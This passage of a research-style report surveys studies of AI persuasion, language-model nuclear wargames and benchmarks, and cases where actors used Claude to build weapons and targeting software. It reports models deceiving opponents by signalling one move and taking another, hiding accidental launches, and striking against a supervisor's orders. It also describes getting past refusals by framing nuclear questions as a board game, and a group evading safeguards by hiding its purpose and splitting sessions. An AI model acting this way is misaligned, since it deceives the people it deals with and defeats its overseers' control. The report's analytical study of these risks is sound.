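Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 claims that the models made. They rated 81% as accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

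The most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points. Models in these conditions made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while the average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of false claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A propagandist therefore doesn't have to lie, and a long list of carefully selected true facts might work as well. AIhub quotes Rand as warning that arguments built on accurate claims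 "can still mislead by omission".

Lin and colleagues instructed their models to stick to facts, yet models that promoted right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that promoted left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai suggest that this may reflect imbalances in the models' knowledge.

### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people signed real petitions, because people can agree with a message without acting on it. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models argued for one of eight causes, such as nuclear disarmament or democratic reform. To sign, participants had to visit a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

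A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organisation an average of eight pence more from a bonus payment.

The models and methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Instructions to focus on facts about the issue were among the best for changing opinions but ranked last of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero in both experiments, at 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few conditions, the true correlation could still be moderate, or even strong in the second experiment.

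Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. An influence operation could therefore mobilise sympathisers without changing anyone's mind. But signing a petition takes a few minutes, so the results may not apply to more demanding actions.

### Why laboratory effects may not carry over

People in these experiments agreed to take part and gave the model their attention. Lin and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), participants had to stay on each page for at least 30 seconds, whereas social media users can scroll past a post in one second. Participants in the *Science* experiments could stop after two exchanges and still receive their fee. They continued for seven on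 average, but they had already chosen to take a paid survey.

Vargiu and Nai point out that real campaigns also contain many competing messages, and that voters can avoid sources they dislike. Distrust reduces the effect further. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT, when arguing for views that most academic economists share, was less persuasive to people who thought it was politically biased. A false persona avoids this distrust only until someone exposes it.

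*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary conditions. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice input, and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for their own purposes. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

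| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in opinion on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of text about basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The effect of hidden persuasion was barely distinguishable from zero. Many users never gave the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had done so with only a third of the participants it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to the platform, but 40% still never encountered the topic.

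Low exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 for people who received the message because of those instructions, which is a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. A passing mention is probably much weaker than a sustained argument. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for persuasion received more than twice as many persuasive messages but were no more persuaded.

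Users also rated the modified chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue more openly to have a larger effect, which would make the attempt easier to detect.

The experiment tested a company's power over its own users, so it is only a partial guide to influence operations. A false persona doesn't have a chatbot's regular users, but its operator can raise a subject at any time. The topic probably made persuasion easier, because few Americans have firm views on basic income. On the other hand, the instructions were deliberately restrained, and the researchers didn't train a model specifically to persuade.

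### How weak operations could still matter

Even a tiny average effect can decide a close election. Suppose a candidate trails by 8,000 votes in an election with 5 million voters. If an operation reaches a tenth of the voters and persuades 1% of them to switch to that candidate, it moves 5,000 votes. That changes the margin by 10,000, so the candidate wins by 2,000. Velez and colleagues accept that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close race. But their estimate of a 1-point change in support has a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points, and none of Anthropic's ratings shows that an operation reached close to a tenth of an electorate.

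Some operations may have goals other than changing votes. Schroeder and colleagues note that Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, also aimed to spread uncertainty and distrust. Some operators might welcome exposure, because discovering fake accounts gives people a reason to doubt real ones. A survey about candidates could miss this damage.

The false consensus that Schroeder and colleagues fear might also have effects that don't appear in a single conversation. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* connects repetition to the illusory truth effect, a well-established finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before. A model could exploit this effect by paraphrasing a claim rather than posting identical text. This evidence supports the mechanism, but the result depends on how many real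 people see the repeated claim, and most of the operations Anthropic found had few authentic readers.

An influence operation can contaminate AI training data without attracting human readers. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few visitors. They infer that the sites are mainly meant for the software that collects text for training language models. These features are reasonable evidence of the operators' aim, but to establish an effect, researchers would have to show that models repeat the network's claims more often than they would without its pages.

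Unread articles could also influence people through search engines and chatbots that look up information. The operators of GTG-54002 designed their articles to improve their sites' search rankings, so a chatbot might cite a page that hardly anyone had visited. Velez and colleagues think that biased sources could have larger effects than the hidden instructions they tested.

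## How language models act in simulated crises

A model that advises a government during a crisis needs to sway only a few people to have an effect, far fewer than an influence operation does. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still shape such a decision by summarising intelligence or drafting the options. Researchers can't observe this in a real nuclear crisis, so they put models into simulated ones and record what the models choose.

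### Escalation ladders and wargames

In 1965, the American strategist Herman Kahn described conflict as a ladder of 44 rungs, from diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. A state can climb one rung at a time or jump several, and some steps, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon, matter more than others. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) shortened the ladder to 30 options and gave each one a value. The table shows eleven of them.

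| Value | Option | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −95 | Complete Surrender | Unconditional withdrawal and reparations |
| −5 | Minimal Concession | A symbolic gesture of restraint |
| 0 | Return to Start Line | Forces go back to where they were before the crisis |
| 40 | Military Posturing | Large exercises and deployments |
| 80 | Major Conventional Operations | A full-scale assault without nuclear weapons |
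| 125 | Nuclear Signaling | A statement that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 175 | Nuclear Posturing | Tactical nuclear weapons move forward |
| 450 | Limited Nuclear Use | A tactical strike on a military target |
| 725 | Expanded Nuclear Campaign | Several tactical strikes and a threat of strategic ones |
| 850 | Strategic Nuclear Threat | A demand for surrender, with major cities as targets |
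| 1000 | Strategic Nuclear War | An attack on the capital and other population centres |

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use against military forces, and strategic ones against an enemy's cities and homeland. The values rank the options, but a step from 850 to 950 isn't ten times as serious as a step from 30 to 40. The models in Payne's study received only the descriptions, not the values.

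A wargame with language models resembles the loop an agent runs in. The researchers' program gives the model a role, a description of the crisis and usually a list of possible actions. The model writes out its reasoning and picks an action. The program then determines the consequences, using either fixed rules or another language model as umpire, adds them to the history and prompts the model for its next move. Some studies test only a single decision, which makes it easy to compare thousands of answers but leaves out the opponent's reply.

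### The first studies

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models lead invented nations while another model generated the consequences of their actions. All five models escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons, giving reasons such as deterrence and the advantage of striking first. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The same paper describes a 2025 experiment with 12 later models that found similar behaviour, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and found that models with stronger reasoning were no safer.

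Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts by giving both the same US–China crisis scenario, without nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers shifted when the scenario changed.

### Payne's tournament

Payne tested how models behave against the same opponent over many turns. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

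The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had more nuclear weapons and better technology, while State Beta had a much larger army. Each turn had three phases:

1. *Reflection.* The model assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own judgement.
2. *Forecast.* It predicted the opponent's next action.
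3. *Decision.* It declared what it intended to do (the signal) and privately chose what it would do (the action).

Both sides chose at the same time. The side with the more forceful action gained territory, and a game usually ended when one side's lead reached five points. Payne also built in accidents. An action at 125 or above had a 5–15% chance of rising by one to three rungs, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

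| Result | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins in open-ended games | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins in games with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached 450 or above | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached 850 or above | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached 1000 | 0% | 14% | 7% |

The wins exclude games in which a model played against itself. The percentages in the last three rows include those games and count each side separately.

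At least one side reached 450 or above in 95% of games and 850 or above in 76%. Payne describes the 95% as games with tactical nuclear use, which may be slightly too high because options 850 and 950 are threats that don't require firing a weapon. He notes three cases in which a side made such a threat before either had used one. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times, accidents raised GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950 to that level.

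In about 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight concessions, the options below zero, even when it was losing badly. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but the mildest option they chose was a return to the start line, which accounted for 7% of actions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

The models differed greatly. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the full 40 turns, and neither went further than saying that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The two games used different scenarios, so the comparison isn't exact.

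Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The program notified the affected model that its move had been unintended and prompted it to consider saying so, but no model ever told its opponent. Opponents usually treated the accident as a sign of aggressive intent. In a real crisis, a leader who had fired by mistake would have a strong reason to explain it quickly.

### How the tournament measured deception

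Payne measured deception as the value of the action minus the value of the signal. On turn 40 of one game, Claude led Alpha, a declining power, against GPT-5.2. During reflection, it had access to its opponent's signals and actions from the previous five turns. It forecast GPT-5.2's next move, then signalled Nuclear Posturing (value 175) but chose Strategic Nuclear Threat (value 850), a gap of +675. Claude's stated reason for going well beyond the move it expected from GPT-5.2 was that its territorial and military position was "catastrophic".

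Claude's actions were within 50 points of its signals 72% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Gemini. Claude's signals matched 84% of its actions below 200 points, but it went further than it had signalled in 70% of its actions between 200 and 500 points and 60% of those above 500. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust while the stakes were low and exploiting it later.

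The measure has two weaknesses. A 50-point tolerance is generous at the bottom of the ladder, where a model that announced military exercises (40) and launched a full-scale assault (80) would count as honest. At the nuclear levels, most neighbouring options are more than 50 points apart, so a one-rung difference usually counts as a mismatch. Some of Claude's apparent honesty at low stakes may therefore come from the scale.

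The other weakness is that, according to Payne's description of the turn, each side saw the other's signal only on the following turn, together with the action. A false signal therefore could not mislead the opponent about the current move, and Claude's signal on turn 40, the last turn of the game, could not mislead the opponent at all. The gaps are good evidence that models signal one thing and do another, but weaker evidence that the false signals helped them win.

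### The effect of deadlines

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won 75% of those with a deadline. The median of its highest action per game rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline. It crossed the 450 threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

In one of the deadline games, GPT-5.2 led a government that faced overthrow if it lost within 20 turns. On turn 18, it signalled a nuclear threat (350) but chose a conventional assault (80). After several such retreats, Gemini predicted a conventional attack on turn 19. GPT-5.2, which was behind on territory, instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes (725), as it had signalled. In its reasoning, it limited the strikes to military targets in the disputed area, but an accident then turned them into a strategic nuclear war.

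Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that human raters prefer. In his view, this training raised the pressure needed to make the model escalate but didn't rule escalation out. Outsiders can't confirm the cause without access to OpenAI's training data. If Payne is right, a safety test without a deadline could make a model look much more cautious than it would be in a real emergency.

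The reversal is based on only 12 games. GPT-5.2 won 0 of 4 games in one condition and 6 of 8 in the other. If its chance of winning had been the same in both, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The change in how far it escalated is more convincing than the change in wins, because it appeared in every deadline game.

It is also uncertain whether the deadline caused the change. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in world power, while the deadline games included an expected nuclear attack and the overthrow of a government. Those scenarios give a leader more reason to take extreme risks, regardless of any deadline. One deadline scenario was only about mineral rights, and GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons there too, which is some evidence for Payne's explanation. A better test would run each scenario with and without a deadline.

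### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues published a much larger study in August 2026, with simpler questions. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, which has the Thunderforge contract for military planning agents. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 are about escalation, and the rest are about whether a state should build nuclear weapons, interfere with another state's nuclear programme or cooperate on arms control.

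The researchers put different countries in the decision-maker's role and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses. The answer options appeared in a new random order every time.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. No model recommended using a nuclear weapon in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude never recommended using one.

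Part of the large gap between this figure and Payne's 95% comes from what each study counts. Payne counts games, each of which contained about 31 decisions, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games of that length would include nuclear use at least once. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scenarios and from having an opponent that fights back.

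#### Repeating the question

All five answers were the same for only 43% of escalation prompts. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

| Model | All five answers the same | Mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
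| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

The advice a planning staff gets therefore depends partly on luck. If a model recommends a nuclear option 20% of the time on a particular question, a staff that asks once will probably not see that advice, but it has a 67% chance of seeing it at least once if it asks five times. A staff that wanted support for a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model gave it.

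Consistency doesn't make a model cautious. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

#### Countries, wording and other subjects

Models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real policy, since Pakistan's doctrine is to threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The benchmark can't separate knowledge of a country's doctrine from prejudice about it.

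Added pressure had a smaller effect. One version of each scenario said that the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These sentences increased the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The share did not change significantly for the other five models.

How much a model escalated in a crisis was a poor predictor of its advice on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the seven other models. Every model almost always advised against building nuclear weapons.

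### How much the setup decides

GPT-5.2 took part in several of the 2026 studies, and each makes it look like a different kind of adviser.

| Test | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear options |
|---|---|
| Payne's open-ended games | Reached 450 or above in 17% of games |
| Payne's deadline games | Reached 450 or above in all games |
| The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
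| Touchent's one-sided nuclear scenario | Launched in 93–100% of answers |

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models on the final round of a contest in which only one side had nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory with no possibility of retaliation, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Five of the nine models launched in most cases even when they were already winning.

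#### Treating the crisis as a game

Several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic board game. With that framing, all nine models answered. A model may recommend a launch because it doesn't treat the deaths in the game as real.

Some of Touchent's results support this explanation. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning and worked in English, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning used moral terms such as "civilians", and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. The model produced its reasoning and its decision together, so the moral terms may not have caused the restraint.

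Launch rates also varied with language. In an evenly balanced contest, Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. In a separate test that kept the prompt in English, telling the model to reason in Japanese instead of English reduced launches from 93% to 37%. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. But telling the model to write out its analysis in English had raised launches in the same scenario from 40% to 93%, so small changes to a prompt can matter as much as a change of language.

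The results are still relevant to real use despite the game objection. A military planning tool would also present a model with scenarios, roles and lists of options, and the model might have no way to tell an exercise from a real crisis. A user who gets a refusal could also call the question a game, as Touchent did.

#### Goals, rules and options

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, suspect that the games cause much of the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they let AI players describe their own moves and set their own aims in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided it again when the analysts gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game ended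 in nuclear use.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and can't say which difference from Payne's design mattered. But Payne's rules seem to favour escalation. The more forceful side gained territory, so a concession could only lose it. A threat against cities counted in full only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. His scenarios also warned leaders that backing down would bring disaster. This makes the complete absence of concessions less surprising, although a cautious human leader might still have tried one.

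A fixed list of options could also push models towards answers they wouldn't otherwise give. Jensen and colleagues checked this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. Models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, where they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Most of their alternatives were close to an option already on the list. The list probably didn't distort the results much, at least in the escalation scenarios.

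#### Training texts

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the texts on which developers train models. Classic works on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length, but much less has been written about how to accept a defeat or stop a war after the first nuclear strike. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely appear in the training data.

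Models may replay history instead of reasoning about the situation. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. The states in Payne's simulation resemble the Cold War powers, so his models could have been imitating accounts of that period in their training data. He replies that the three models behaved very differently with identical briefings, and that each kept its style whichever state it led. This is a reasonable answer to the concern about simple imitation, but all three models could still share a general bias.

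The explanations are compatible, since a model trained mostly on text about coercion might use coercion only when a game rewards winning. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, varying whether it has a set goal and whether it picks moves from a list. This inexpensive test would show how much of the escalation comes from the game.

Other simulations produce milder results. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes an analyst's simulations with AI models, in which nuclear use was usually limited and most conflicts ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining amid severe damage. The analyst reached similar conclusions in exercises without AI.

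### Comparisons with people

A high rate of escalation is hard to interpret without knowing what people would do with the same briefing. Payne's study had no human players. Jensen and colleagues also left out a human baseline, because experts disagree so much that a baseline would have required answers from a wide range of people.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with groups of US graduate students in four non-nuclear simulations, including a wildfire and a dispute over Greenland. The models chose the same action as the students 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% in the second. Each question offered three to six options, so random choices would match the students' about 17–33% of the time. By the second round, the models therefore matched the students no more often than chance.

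A model that disagreed with the students didn't necessarily choose badly, and two groups of students might also have disagreed. Both the models and the students took more severe actions in the second round. The models mostly justified their actions by appealing to stability and cooperation, with little attention to what an opponent might do. This is almost the opposite of the calculating threats in Payne's tournament, and is another sign that a model's behaviour depends heavily on the setting.

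*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares the moves of eight models in a simulated dispute over Greenland with the behaviour of states in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. This avoids relying on students for comparison, but the historical record contains no nuclear war between great powers. Panda and Reddie add that games between models provide data about models and can't replace games with human players in the study of how leaders behave.

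Newer models may act differently. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the most recent in these studies, and more capable models such as GPT-6.2 Astra have since replaced them. Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the versions they tested. They also warn that adding documents, tools and standing instructions could change a model's advice, so a defence ministry would need to test the whole system it planned to use.

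Matlin (2026) draws a stricter conclusion in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, arguing that no wargame with language models should inform military plans or crisis decisions without an auditable safety case, a documented argument for the system's safety that others can check. In an open-ended game where a model both plays and umpires, its text determines what a state attempts and what happens as a result, so a bias towards escalation can enter twice. For now, Matlin would use wargames with language models only to look for failures in models that could influence real decisions.

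## How agents enter military targeting and weapons

Wargames mostly test whether a model would escalate a conflict, a decision leaders seldom face. Once a war is under way, armed forces decide many times a day what to strike next. Language models can take part either as agents that help choose targets during the fighting or as coding agents that write software in advance for a weapon to run on its own.

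### From sensor data to a strike

Military planners call the steps that lead to an attack a kill chain. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gives a common version: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Fixing a target means locating it precisely enough to act.

Suppose a brigade wants to destroy a mobile radar that guides enemy air-defence missiles. Intercepted signals suggest that the radar is near a village.

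| Step | What people do | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Send a drone, which photographs a truck | Advise by summarising reports, or act by redirecting the drone |
| Identification | Conclude that the truck carries the radar | Advise by proposing a label, or choose if nobody checks it |
| Ranking | Put the radar ahead of a fuel depot | Choose what the commander sees first |
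| Approval | Weigh the radar's military value against the likely harm to villagers | Advise by drafting the case for and against |
| Strike | Launch a weapon at the truck | Act by sending the launch order or controlling the weapon |
| Assessment | Check whether the radar still works | Advise by comparing images from before and after |

An agent's part in these steps counts as decision support as long as a person decides whether to attack. An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention, according to the UN guidance cited in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Many weapons combine human choice with automatic steering. On current Ukrainian attack drones, for example, an operator picks the target and onboard software flies the last few hundred metres.

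AI systems that produce target lists are harder to classify as autonomous weapons. The Israeli military has reportedly used two such systems, Lavender and Gospel, to produce very long lists of targets for a human operator to approve. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, told Scientific American that this has "automated, essentially, the targeting element", even though it falls outside the strict definition.

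### Two weapons projects built with Claude

#### GTG-27005, a drone swarm

GTG-27005 was a small Russian team, probably freelancers, with ties to a regional university. It claimed funding from Russia's Defence Ministry and other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. From mid-May 2026, the team used Claude Code to write and test software for a swarm of explosive drones.

A small language model on board the drone would decide whether to attack, observe or return to base. Other software would use a camera to steer it to its target and would give the command to detonate. The possible targets included a class labelled "person", and the design did not require anyone to approve an attack. The finished swarm would therefore have been an autonomous weapon under the UN definition.

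The team trained its image classifier on Ukrainian combat footage, labeling targets as "enemy" or "friendly". Neither label fits a civilian or a surrendering soldier, both of whom the laws of war protect. The two armies also use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, which would make mistakes likely even among military targets.

The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. The team's demonstrations used a fixed strike point in Ukraine's Donetsk region, but Anthropic doesn't report that the swarm ever flew.

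#### GTG-17002, a targeting suite

GTG-17002 was a user in China whom Anthropic considers a defence researcher, with links to institutions that include the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences. The user built about 16 software modules for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. They estimated what an opponent's radars could detect and how well jamming would work against them. They then ranked targets by value and vulnerability, and assigned jamming flights to those targets over a campaign of several days.

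Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar, air-defence missile batteries and major air bases. This shows what the user had in mind, but it isn't evidence of a decision to attack, since armed forces plan for many wars they never fight.

The suite went through 12 versions. Anthropic reports no use by a military unit and no test against real radar data. The user had connected the suite to another model on an internal network, so at least part of the system could probably keep working after Anthropic banned the accounts. Unlike the Russian swarm, the suite was decision support, because someone else would still have had to order the flights.

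#### How far the projects got

Anthropic describes two more projects that used Claude to develop weapons.

| Case | Product | Furthest stage reported |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-87001, northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | A test firing that apparently failed |
| GTG-27005, Russia | Autonomous drone swarm | Simulation, with code on real boards |
| GTG-17002, China | Software for ranking and jamming air defences | Twelfth version, with no reported military use |
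| GTG-17001, China | Control system for an anti-torpedo weapon | A technical proposal of over 200 pages and parts of the software |

The Yemeni group came closest to a working weapon. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Within hours of a failed test firing, the group asked Claude to help explain the failure. Claude's safeguards had blocked many of the group's requests, but the group hid its purpose and split the work across sessions.

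In all four cases, the users already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. Claude mainly replaced programmers, and how much time this saved is unknown. Anthropic knows of no working weapon produced by any of the projects.

### How well models find people and guide drones

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities, published evaluations of both targeting and weapons engineering in September 2026.

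#### Finding people

In one test, models had to work out which social media accounts belonged to the same person and whether that person was of interest to an investigation. The test used synthetic material about invented protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. A typical case contained about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview produced a full assessment in about 11 minutes.

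Another test used 6,000 real photographs without location data. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 kilometres, and it placed 24% of the photographs within one kilometre. The best human players of GeoGuessr, a game about recognising places, have a median error of 151 kilometres, but they judged different images, so the comparison is only rough.

Researchers also tested whether six models could find the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of their posts. For 135 users (8%), at least one model's guess was within a kilometre of their home, but the researchers think 23 of these were mostly luck. Most of the other 112 users had named a street, a campus building or a venue in their posts.

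These results matter more for surveillance than for air strikes. Knowing that someone lives within a kilometre of a point may be enough to send an investigator, but an air strike must be accurate to within a few metres. The Red Team did not test whether models could locate a battlefield target in near real time.

#### Writing guidance software

In the weapons tests, models wrote flight software for a simulated small drone and revised it using data from test flights. They did not fly the drone themselves. In the attack test, each model had 12 launches per trial to hit a vehicle that was in the drone camera's view at the start. In another test, the drone dropped weights, and a flight succeeded if its median miss was within five metres, roughly the lethal radius of a grenade.

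| Success rate | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Hitting a vehicle at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Hitting a vehicle, all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Dropping weights on a slowly moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | Under half |
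| Dropping weights on a weaving target in gusts | 28% | 4% | 7% | Almost none | Almost none |

Each attack setting had 60 launches from only five trials, so the gap between 80% and 70% could easily be due to chance. The gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 is too large for that. The attack rates include early launches, when a model was still finding its mistakes, so its final software may be better than its score indicates.

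Simulation leaves out much of what makes real weapons fail, including faulty hardware and complicated scenery. But a real engineer could search the web, borrow existing software and add a better camera. Anthropic treats the results as a minimum for what people could achieve with these models. That is plausible for the software, but the tests don't cover explosives, manufacturing or crew training. The company also uses the results to argue for protecting democracies' lead in computer chips, a policy it already supported.

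Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tested a related task, in which a drone had to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, divided the task into five parts and set a standard for each using software its staff had written with coding agents. Claude Fable 5 matched the standard at least once on four parts, but on average on only three. Its weakness was building a map from video. In a real flight, it followed a person more closely than Andon Labs' software did, but it also flew into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

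### State use and the dispute over Claude

Public evidence shows that armed forces have access to language models, but it rarely shows what the models contributed to a particular operation. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that US forces had used Claude, through software from the data company Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It is not publicly known whether Claude helped plan the raid or only summarised documents. In April 2026, Rickli and Knappe still considered many real-world uses of agents experimental and rather limited in effectiveness.

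The evidence about China and Russia is thinner. Anthropic's cases involve researchers and freelancers with possible state ties, and none shows a military unit using a language model in combat.

#### The two prohibitions

Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to require "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept similar terms, and the company refused on 26 February. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* describes the collapse of Anthropic's $200 million contract.

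In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Companies that do business with the military would also have to stop using Claude in the department's systems.

The department argues that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military can carry out, and that a restricted model might stop working during one. Anthropic replies that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. The ban on autonomous warfare would not by itself stop an officer from using Claude to rank targets, as long as a person approved each strike.

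#### The court cases

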